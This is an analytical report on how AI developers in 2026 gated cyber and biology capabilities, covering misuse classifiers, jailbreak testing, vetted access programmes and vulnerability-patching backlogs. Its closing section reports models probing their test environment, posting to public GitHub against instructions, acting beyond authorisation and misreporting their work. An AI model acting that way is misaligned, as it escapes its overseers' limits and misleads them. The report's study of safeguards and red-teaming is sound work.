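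This is the base-rate problem, which affects any search for something rare. Even a very accurate classifier's flag is weak evidence against a user, so a developer that closed accounts after one flag would mostly punish innocent people. Checking every flag by hand, at five minutes each, would take one person about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks.

A second automated check of the blocked requests can greatly reduce the number of innocent ones blocked. If it clears 90% of the innocent requests and keeps 99% of the malicious ones blocked, about 1,000 innocent requests and 98 attacks remain blocked, and the malicious share of blocked requests rises from 1% to 9%. Real checks would probably help less, because different classifiers often flag the same requests.

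The developer can also make the classifier more or less strict. The table shows the trade-off for the same 10 million requests, using invented error rates.

| Setting | Attacks stopped, of 100 | Legitimate requests blocked | Malicious share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Medium: catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Strict: catches 99.9%, wrongly flags 1% | 99.9 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

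Moving from loose to medium stops nine more attacks and blocks 9,000 more legitimate requests, or 1,000 for each attack stopped. Moving from medium to strict blocks another 100,000 legitimate requests for each additional attack stopped. That could be a good trade for stopping a biological weapon but a poor one for stopping the defacement of a website. A developer may therefore reasonably be much stricter about virology than about web security.

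Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But those attempts would also produce about 99 flags from the same person, so the classifier is much more useful when combined with monitoring that can detect repeated flags across sessions.

### What biologists and security researchers lose

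A classifier that wrongly flags an average of 0.1% of requests can block a much larger share of those about security or biology, because a request for a recipe or a holiday plan almost never looks like an attack. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 10,000 of 10 million requests, all of them among the 1% that concern security or biology. It then blocks one in ten of those requests. An agent that makes 20 such requests during a task would finish without an interruption only 12% of the time, while most other users would never notice the classifier.

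In biology, some of the most valuable work closely resembles the most dangerous. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Another is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Malicious users can present their work as legitimate research like this, so a classifier based only on topic has to either block or allow both.

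Security researchers have the same difficulty, since defenders test a system by attacking it. Fable 5.1 still redirects requests to weaker Opus models if they involve writing exploits, scanning compiled programs for flaws, or penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems. Fried reports that OpenAI acknowledges its limits on Astra will also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing vulnerabilities. The blocks therefore do security harm as well as commercial harm, because a flaw that a defender misses when a request is wrongly flagged stays open to attackers.

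The argument for verification programmes, which give professionals looser safeguards than the public, is that vetting lowers the share of requests that are malicious. If one request in ten thousand from a group is malicious, a developer can justify far fewer restrictions than if one in a hundred is.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April, Anthropic planned to try new safeguards on an Opus model before releasing any model as powerful as Mythos Preview to the public. By June, Claude Opus 4.8 was generally available, and vetted security professionals could apply to use it for work that the safeguards would otherwise affect. In the month before the next launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards.

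On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Fable 5 was for the public and had the strongest safeguards the company had applied to any model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of vetted partners. The model fell in the lower of two tiers of cyber risk under Anthropic's compliance framework, but the company thought the model's test results were strong enough to justify the extra safeguards.

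Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so someone who makes a request look slightly safer than it is may gain access only to harmless work. The margin was much wider than in any earlier launch, and in biology it covered almost all requests.

Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 notified users of the switch. This fallback makes a wrong flag less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer, though from a weaker model. It also limits what an attacker can gain. Because the classifiers fired so consistently in tests, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave no uplift on cyber tasks compared with Opus 4.8. That conclusion depends on the classifiers continuing to work, because the model behind them is more capable than Opus 4.8.

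Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. That is a good result for most customers, but the remaining sessions were probably concentrated among the same few professions. The company chose to accept these fallbacks rather than hold Fable 5 back until its biology safeguards were much better, which it estimates would have delayed general release by weeks or months.

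### Why Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The order applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. Willison (2026) quotes the company's statement that the government's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern".

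Anthropic suspended both models for everyone worldwide because its account system had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A developer with such a check could have complied without cutting off its American customers.

Anthropic gives the fuller explanation, tracing the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models.

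Anthropic concluded that the technique had only reached into the safety margin and had exposed no ability specific to Mythos-class models. The comparison with other models supports that conclusion for the flaws in Amazon's report. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have made possible, because the other models worked on flaws that someone had already found. Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in getting its product back on sale.

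Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small share of cases, the model may still give some information, which Anthropic says is too general to help an attacker. Anthropic also says CAISI researchers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

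The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July. Anthropic had also promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. Anthropic's account doesn't show how much the promises or the classifier influenced the decision.

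In the following months Anthropic relaxed the blocks.

| Date in 2026 | Change to Fable's safeguards | Effect on legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with almost all biology and a wide range of cyber requests blocked | Many harmless requests went to Opus 4.8 |
| 1 July | New cyber classifier after Amazon's report | More wrong flags in routine coding |
| 7 August | Biology classifier retrained with more detailed rules | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests |
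| 1 September | Fable 5.1 permitted to look for software flaws, but not to write exploits | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code |

Neither percentage proves that the classifiers became more accurate. Cyber interventions fell partly because the rules now permitted finding flaws. For biology, Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally respond to dangerous content, but its August post doesn't say how much the classifier misses. A developer can always reduce wrong flags by making a classifier less strict, so to show that the classifier improved, it would have to publish the rates of both wrong flags and misses before and after the change.

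The September change also casts doubt on the June suspension. Amazon's researchers had mostly got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic now allows any customer to do with Fable 5.1. If it is reasonable to allow this, the vulnerability-finding in Amazon's report was a poor reason to withdraw the model. The exploit demonstration is a better reason, because Anthropic still blocks that kind of work.

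### What the public version of Astra refuses

The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests that OpenAI allows only from testers and vetted defenders. OpenAI says it put particular effort into training Astra to refuse, in addition to using the classifiers it had already strengthened for GPT-5.6.

The two companies' figures don't show which public model is safer, because they measure different things. OpenAI's 91.5% is the share of jailbreak attempts that the model itself refused, while Anthropic's 99.3% is the share of undisguised exploit attempts that its classifiers flagged. A fair comparison would send the same requests to both products, with all their safeguards switched on, and count the harmful answers and the wrongly blocked requests.

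Astra's public version has another safeguard that may interrupt harmless work, a monitoring system that checks the model's reasoning and actions for anything the user hasn't authorised. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. For businesses that use Astra through the API, which connects the model to their own software, the task stops without a review. OpenAI warns that interruptions can happen in long-running tasks and in work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

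OpenAI also claims that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to harmful requests and refuses fewer harmless ones. This is consistent with its warning about interruptions, because the claim is about the model's answers, while interruptions can come from any layer. A user may therefore get fewer refusals from the model while the system around it stops more tasks.

### How testers judge the safeguards

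Developers often report how long people tried to break a safeguard. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. The company said more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

If testers find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as about one every 330 hours, at the usual 95% confidence level. Fifty people working full-time put in 2,000 hours a week, so at that rate they would find about six a week. This calculation assumes that attackers are as skilled as the testers and make steady progress. A few excellent testers may also find more than many ordinary ones. Anthropic reported that the UK institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief first test.

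Known weaknesses are easier to check for. OpenAI repeats earlier jailbreaks on each new version to check that a change hasn't reopened a gap, and uses automated attackers to look for new ones. Developers can run tests like these thousands of times at little cost. But a model that resists known jailbreaks may still fail against a technique nobody has tried, so developers also need people to look for new techniques.

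After launch, outside researchers can continue the search. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic opened a scheme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where they could submit possible cyber jailbreaks. The number of reports would be a poor measure of danger, because many jailbreaks unlock very little. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, therefore began drafting a severity scale with four criteria:

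- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people can find or obtain it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. A shared scale could have given the company and the government a common basis to discuss the June case. The scale's weakness is that the companies drafting it also sell the models being scored. An outside body could apply the same four criteria with less reason to score a jailbreak leniently.

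Anthropic commissioned two outside organisations to test Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, and the security company Gray Swan ran automated tests. In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. In June it had reported no universal jailbreak, which may not be the same standard. The June draft, which classes jailbreaks by severity, gives only one example of its most severe class, a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks. Nobody can use a model that way before its release, so the September result means little without a fuller definition of "critical".

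Outside testers who see only the finished product have to trust much of what the developer says about it. Anthropic has since given evaluators from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei had called for such evaluators across the industry in September. With enough access, evaluators could check whether a published catch rate came from a typical test or the most favourable one, and what the classifiers missed.

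In a written safety case, a developer combines such evidence into one argument. For a public model, the developer might argue that the classifiers stop nearly all known attacks, that experts need many days to find a new jailbreak, and that monitoring would detect its use before much harm was done. Setting out the steps makes a weak one easier to find. If monitoring takes a week to detect an attacker who can do serious harm in a day, the argument fails, however good the classifiers are.

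None of these methods determines how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's announcement of Astra's safeguards gives no percentage, number of test hours or maximum rate of successful jailbreaks, and Anthropic's posts on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 don't give a pass mark either.

Developers have good reasons to avoid a single pass mark for safeguards. A developer could train a classifier to do well on one test without making the model safer, and a 1% failure rate is far more serious for biological weapons than for spam. But developers could publish a minimum score for each subject, commission the tests from outsiders, and report how often the classifier misses harmful requests and how often it blocks harmless ones. Without a minimum set in advance, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed or the company lowered its standard.

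### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed a pause in general release. The reason was Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which he said "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to CyberScoop.

A classifier that is good enough for one model can be too weak for the next. Suppose it misses 1% of attacks, and each successful attack with the new model would do ten times as much harm. To keep the total expected harm the same, the developer has to reduce the miss rate to 0.1%. The strict setting in the earlier table achieves this, but it blocks 100,000 legitimate requests instead of 10,000. A better classifier could reduce the miss rate without blocking so many legitimate requests, but it takes time to build.

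In June Anthropic accepted many wrong flags to release Fable 5 sooner, but in November it chose to wait. That decision is some evidence that its unpublished standard affects when it releases models, because the company delayed products it could have sold. It doesn't show how strict the standard is or how far the classifiers fell short.

This pause is separate from a six-week delay in the same essay, which applies to the start of training for Anthropic's next model, as Scripps News and Business Today report. Some reports conflate the two. CyberScoop, for example, describes the six weeks as extra time before a model's public release. Amodei attributed the release pause to a specific weakness in the classifiers, but called the training delay a proactive step rather than a response to an incident.

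## Who may use a held-back model, and what have they done with it?

Most outside users of held-back models are security teams that the developer has vetted. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each run a programme for them. By October 2026, members of Anthropic's programme alone had reported more than 100,000 software flaws, but only a small share of them had a fix. Attackers exploited more flaws in 2026, though the published figures don't show whether AI models helped them.

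### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members could use Mythos Preview to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, examine compiled programs and test their systems by attacking them.

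Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, which mainly pay for finding flaws, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups, which can use it to pay people to deal with the reports. It therefore committed up to about 25 times as much to finding flaws as to fixing them.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the June additions included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. It also cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that, to the company's knowledge, no developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model's cyber abilities. Fable 5, which Anthropic released the following week, avoided this problem by blocking a lot of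 harmless work as well.

A separate programme had offered vetted security teams looser safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced on 6 October that the company was merging the two programmes into one with three tiers, all including Mythos 5.1.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the tiers. Defense Access covers everyday protective work. Anthropic expects many companies to qualify for it and aims to answer them within days. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks and may take a few weeks to obtain. Specialized Access is for the few organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews those applicants with the US government, and Glasswing's existing members move into this tier.

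Anthropic measured the difference between the tiers with CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model must plan and carry out an attack in several stages. Claude Opus 5.5 tried each challenge five times at each tier. With the public safeguards, all 50 attempts ended at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the safeguards stopped 46 attempts and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, the safeguards stopped none, and the model completed 34.

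The benchmark tests attacks, which Defense Access isn't meant to allow, so the 46 blocks don't show whether the tier is useful to defenders. The four successes show that a dishonest member of this tier, the lowest, could sometimes complete an attack. Anthropic therefore still depends on vetting and monitoring, even where its safeguards block most offensive work.

### Daybreak and Fairwind

OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme into two tiers in August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders and reserves the specialised cyber models for Daybreak Red. OpenAI now gives all Red members GPT-5.6 Cyber but requires separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Blue members get fewer refusals on some general-purpose models, such as GPT-6 Sol. They can use GPT-6 Astra only with the same safeguards as the public, although OpenAI says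 it is working on changing this.

Google launched Fairwind on 2 September with more than 650 partners. Flynn (2026) says in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms get access first. They initially received Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a small specialised model, and CodeMender, a harness for finding and repairing flaws. Members therefore don't have to build their own harness, which would be a lot of work for a hospital's security team.

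| Programme | Who can join | What it unlocks | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security teams, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No simulated attacks |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | No ransomware or tests of high-risk safety systems |
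| Anthropic, Specialized Access | A few organisations, reviewed with the US government | Tests of high-risk systems, with the fewest blocks | Only systems they are authorised to test |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Verified individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general-purpose models | No specialised cyber models; Astra as for the public |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Specialised cyber models; fewer refusals on Astra | No use for customers or on systems without permission |
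| Google, Fairwind | Governments, critical infrastructure, major technology platforms | Gemini cyber models with CodeMender | Internal security teams only; no sharing or resale |

The companies control access in similar ways. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that Red Team Access requires proof of the applicant's business and sign-in methods that resist phishing. OpenAI requires individuals to verify their identity and use a physical security key. International Business Times reports that OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks by default, and checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on organisations, which must then track their employees' use of the model.

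Anthropic generally requires members to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse. Its temporary exception for organisations already approved to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 without data retention applies here too, which weakens monitoring of some of the users with the fewest restrictions.

None of these tiers gives biologists a way to get access. Anthropic's safety policy allows vetted exemptions from its biological safeguards, but permission is harder to define in biology. A developer can limit a security team to testing computers the team owns, but a biologist who learns how to alter a virus can use that knowledge in other laboratories. Vetting would have to rely more on the biologist's institution, its safety approvals and the purpose of the project.

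### How many flaws have owners fixed?

In April, fewer than 1% of Mythos Preview's findings had been completely fixed. Anthropic's later counts show the progress since then in open-source software. In May, Anthropic reported how many possible flaws the model had found and how many of them people had checked. Coopersmith (2026) relayed the number of reports and patches to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from the same dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) updates.

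| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Findings that people had checked | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Findings they confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Over those five months, the share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%. But the number without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500, because maintainers received about 650 new reports a month and patched about 100 flaws. They patched roughly 3% of this growing backlog each month, less than the slow rate of 5% in the earlier worked example.

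The true patch rate is probably a little higher, because some reports are wrong and need no patch, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without telling Anthropic. Even so, the delay led maintainers to fix far fewer flaws in open-source software than defenders would want from a head start of four or five months.

The model's severity ratings were evidently less reliable than an early sample had made them look. In April, contractors agreed exactly with 89% of the ratings in a sample of 198. In May, reviewers checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and confirmed 1,094 of them at those levels. They downgraded almost a third of the findings that proved real.

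Glasswing's partners report far larger numbers of flaws in their own systems. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* gives at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's open-source scanning had added another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total are rated high or critical. Punto Informatico reports over 9,300 patches so far, which would cover about 7% of the total if each patch fixed one flaw.

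The partner figures come from a survey of 33 organisations, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times larger. Glasswing had about 200 members by June, about six times the number that answered, so the estimate is reasonable if the others found similar numbers of flaws. But organisations with the most to report may have been the most likely to answer. Outsiders also can't check the flaws in private code, so the open-source figures are better evidence, even though they are smaller.

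### Results at browsers and the Linux kernel

Whether the repairs stop attacks matters more than how many flaws are fixed. Some evidence that they do comes from Pwn2Own Berlin, a spring contest where researchers win prizes for breaking into widely used software. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that two days before the contest, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw found with GPT-5.5, and five of the six planned Firefox entries then withdrew. Most likely, several teams had found the same flaw and built their attacks on it, though some may have withdrawn for other reasons.

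OpenAI says it also reported two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that together bypassed one of the engine's protections. Google fixed the problem and gave it a public identifier. OpenAI had found more than 400 flaws in an operating system kernel by August, and it found 948 when it searched Linux in October.

Only 61 of the 948 findings had fixes when the analysis ended, although Linux has many active developers. OpenAI has since sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. It started with the most serious ones at the kernel community's suggestion, according to Help Net Security. Sending all 948 at once might have delayed the urgent repairs.

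### Are most of the reported flaws real?

VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, compared Anthropic's claims with the public ledger of its disclosures. Five months into Glasswing, the ledger listed 202 fixed findings in 113 projects and a larger number that Anthropic had withdrawn or that duplicated others. VulnCheck therefore questions Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4% of the findings were true positives.

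The two results can both be right, because a reviewer checks whether the flaw exists, while a maintainer also needs to know whether someone has already reported it and whether it puts users at risk. A reviewer can therefore confirm a duplicate report that gives the maintainer nothing new to fix.

Duplicate reports are common because many people now search the same code with similar tools, as OpenAI's Linux search showed. They waste maintainers' time, but a flaw that several people can find also needs to be fixed quickly.

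VulnCheck also cites Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos reported five flaws in curl, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability. That is far below a 90% success rate, but people had already searched curl intensively for flaws. When few real flaws remain in a program, false alarms make up a larger share of the reports.

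In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) said there was "something fishy about the data" because almost none of the flaws had a patch. The flaws were probably not invented, since maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports by November. Schneier's complaint about missing details is harder to dismiss, because outsiders can't yet tell how serious most of the unpatched flaws are.

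### Why repair became the slow step

A developer can search for flaws faster by running more agents, but people still have to confirm each flaw and decide how to fix it. OpenAI's agents listed possible Linux flaws within hours, but the whole analysis took ten days. The May report on Glasswing said progress was now "limited by how quickly we can verify, disclose, and patch", according to the technology site devtake.

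By November, outside security firms had checked only 17% of Anthropic's open-source findings, leaving a large backlog in verification alone. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, with a warning that some might be false. This gets reports to maintainers sooner, but it shifts some of the checking from paid reviewers to the maintainers, who may be volunteers.

Writing the patch is only part of the remaining work. In SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program*, security specialist Fowler lists testing, deployment, limited resources and the need to keep systems running as other constraints. A hospital, for example, cannot take its patient records offline whenever a supplier issues an update. Someone has to test the new version with the hospital's other software and find a safe time to install it.

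Organisations that own their code can repair it faster. Devtake reports that companies patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, a tool from Anthropic, at a time when open-source maintainers had patched only 97 of the flaws in the table. A company can order its programmers to stop other work and fix a flaw, whereas someone outside who reports a flaw can only ask the maintainer to fix it. The reported average of two weeks to patch a confirmed critical flaw leaves out flaws that nobody had fixed yet, so it should be read with care.

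Models can also write patches, and ITPro quotes OpenAI calling automated patch generation "essential" at the current rate of discovery. A good patch saves a maintainer hours, but a bad one can break the software or leave the flaw only partly fixed, so someone who knows the code has to review each patch. If AI companies want repairs to keep up with discovery, paying for more reviewers would probably help more than paying for another search for flaws.

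### What attackers did in the same months

ITPro reports figures from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, showing that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month more than doubled between the start of the year and October. The number that attackers exploited rose similarly.

The figures don't link the rise to any particular model. Attackers may have used AI to write exploits, but they also had many more published flaws to choose from, partly because defenders were using AI to find them. The share of published flaws that attackers exploited may therefore have stayed about the same. Investigators may also have become better at noticing attacks.

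A more useful figure would be the number of flaws that attackers exploited before anyone had disclosed them, known as zero-day vulnerabilities. A sharp rise would suggest that attackers had gained a new ability to find them. Investigators would still struggle to identify the model involved, because a finished exploit usually looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. The developer's records could establish a link if the attacker had used a model on the developer's servers, but not if the attacker had run an open-weight model on their own computer.

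OpenAI has evidence that people intend to misuse its models. When it released GPT-6 Cyber, it said of its models in general that it was "also seeing more attempts to use them to cause harm". Attempts don't always succeed, and better monitoring would also raise the number detected. The statement is still a reason to expect that some people would misuse a stronger model if they could.

### Who has to wait?

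All eleven of Glasswing's launch partners are American. They make or run software that much of the world depends on, which is the best argument for admitting them first. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a small clinic in another country benefits from the update without using Mythos.

That argument doesn't cover software the clinic bought from a small local supplier, or a server its staff set up badly. Organisations like this need their own help, and many have nobody who could use a frontier model if they got one. They may also be slow to install large companies' updates, so the early fixes would protect them later than others.

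Other governments have the expertise but depend on American companies. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says the June expansion of Glasswing covered more than 15 countries. Yet a foreign organisation that wants Specialized Access to test its power grid faces a review involving the US government. Washington had already shown in June, with its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that it was willing to cut off foreign users. These governments therefore have good reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve, even if they get access to a better closed one.

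Independent researchers can join Defense Access or Daybreak Blue but generally not the higher tiers. OpenAI said in August that both Daybreak tiers were open to approved individuals, but it now accepts only organisations for Red, with some exceptions. This limits people with a strong record of finding flaws on their own, and leaves newcomers few ways to build the record that Anthropic asks individual researchers to show.

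### TechCrunch on Daybreak Blue

In November, Fernholz's TechCrunch report *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* described how one such researcher used Daybreak Blue. Max Justicz, who runs the technology side of a robotics start-up and studies security as a hobby, asked GPT-5.6 Sol to look for more flaws in code where he had previously found one. Two hours later, it had found a severe flaw that could let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. The Debian Project, which maintains the code, has issued a patch.

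Justicz says OpenAI has since "nerfed" Daybreak Blue, making it less useful for finding flaws. One possible explanation is that, under OpenAI's current rules, Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards. Researchers have to choose between an older model with fewer limits and a newer one with the same limits the public gets. That wouldn't explain a decline in the older models themselves, if there was one.

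Defenders had complained about refusals before. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. Attackers can avoid refusals by modifying an open-weight model. The altered GLM-5.3 refused 6% of harmful requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol under Daybreak Blue completed 2% of OpenAI's sensitive ones. The requests were different, but the gap is large enough to make the defenders' complaint credible for exploit work. The evidence is weaker for finding flaws, which Justicz managed to do with Blue.

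OpenAI replies that it wants to "dramatically expand" Daybreak to organisations of every size, independent researchers and open-source maintainers. In a policy paper, it calls its general approach "controlled acceleration" and argues for getting advanced models to a broad range of trusted defenders while keeping them under supervision. The programme had only thousands of security professionals in November, according to Fernholz, so the expansion is still far from complete.

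OpenAI has committed $1 billion over six months to subsidise Daybreak access for local governments, community banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a second route to access, in which approved security companies build the models into services they sell. That could suit a small bank better than direct access, because the security company would also provide the staff.

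The $1 billion would pay for about 800 searches the size of the Linux one. But few local governments have a large codebase of their own to search, and most need help installing updates and replacing old equipment. Flynn reports that Google has spent $36 million on help of this kind, through 35 clinics that provide free, hands-on security support to over 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and local utilities. That is about $29,000 per organisation, which is modest but probably suits their needs better than a larger credit for a model.

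Fernholz also compares the $1.2 million cost of the Linux search with the roughly $6 million that OpenAI spent on a fluid dynamics problem, and asks whether the company puts enough into defence. OpenAI researcher Eric Wallace replies that it now devotes "a significant amount" of its frontier computing to flaws in open-source software, at no charge. Repair already lags behind discovery, so a much bigger search budget might increase the backlog of unrepaired flaws more than it improves safety.

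Justicz's experience shows why OpenAI might limit Daybreak Blue. He says he got in by uploading a photo of his driving licence, and a criminal could do the same with a real or stolen one. OpenAI has since required all individual members to use physical security keys, which prevent someone from taking over a member's account but don't keep out dishonest applicants. Checking each person's work more strictly would let OpenAI remove more of the limits, but it would take longer and exclude some capable amateurs.

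### Access without permission

At least a few unauthorised parties gained access to Claude Mythos within about a month of its announcement, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev, which appears to reproduce a report from The Verge. This report is weaker evidence than a statement from Anthropic, and access alone doesn't mean anyone used the model for an attack.

Wider access makes such cases more likely. If each member organisation had an independent 1% chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one case would be about 40% with 50 members and 87% with 200. With 650, the size of Fairwind in September, a case would be almost certain. The 1% is invented, but any programme that admits hundreds of organisations has to plan for an outsider getting in.

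Developers can limit the harm an intruder does by giving each employee a separate login, accepting requests only from known networks and watching for unusual use. They can also cut off one member without closing the programme, if they notice the intruder in time. Another drawback of data retention exceptions is that the developer has fewer records to help it discover that the person using an account isn't the one it vetted.

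## Is a model safe while it stays inside the company?

Keeping a model inside the company prevents customers from misusing it, but the model can still do harm by acting outside its instructions. Developers held models back in 2026 because of both risks. The best-known incident of a model acting outside its instructions was caused mainly by one that OpenAI never meant to release.

### Misuse and unauthorised behaviour

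Misuse occurs when a person wants something harmful and the model helps. A model can also do things it has no permission to do, even when the person's request is harmless. Τα Νέα's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026) describes a mild example of this unauthorised behaviour, which OpenAI disclosed in July. An internal model spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its test environment, then opened a public request on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, although its instructions were to share the results on Slack, a workplace chat service. Vetting customers would not have helped, because no customer was involved.

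Amodei makes the same distinction. He thinks the risk of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them, while the risk of losing control depends on how carefully the developer trains a model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong.

Restricting customer access does not stop a developer from running a model during training, testing and internal use. Models are often trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for passing tests, so they take many actions before customers can use them. Testers then switch off some safeguards to measure what a model can do. When the company deploys the model internally, it may also work on the company's own code and systems. Keeping customers out does reduce the number of tasks a model runs, and so the chances for something to go wrong.

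Better hacking skills make a model's unauthorised behaviour more dangerous, even if it becomes no more frequent. A model that can find zero-day vulnerabilities may escape from a sandbox that would usually contain a weaker model.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also fell short in how it reported its work to users.

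Most of the other details come from a Wall Street Journal report. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model could continue a task without asking permission and use outside tools even when that might be unsafe. But it was also less prone to stopping before it had finished a difficult task, which OpenAI calls "model laziness".

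Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permissions while still letting it push through obstacles. This is a plausible explanation for the model's faults, because training that rewards a model for getting past a missing file or a broken tool may also teach it to get past a deliberate restriction.

OpenAI gave no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the model was slightly or much worse than its predecessor. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compares the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He supports the decision but notes that the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield calls for enforceable rules set by governments and thinks slowing AI development isn't the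 point.

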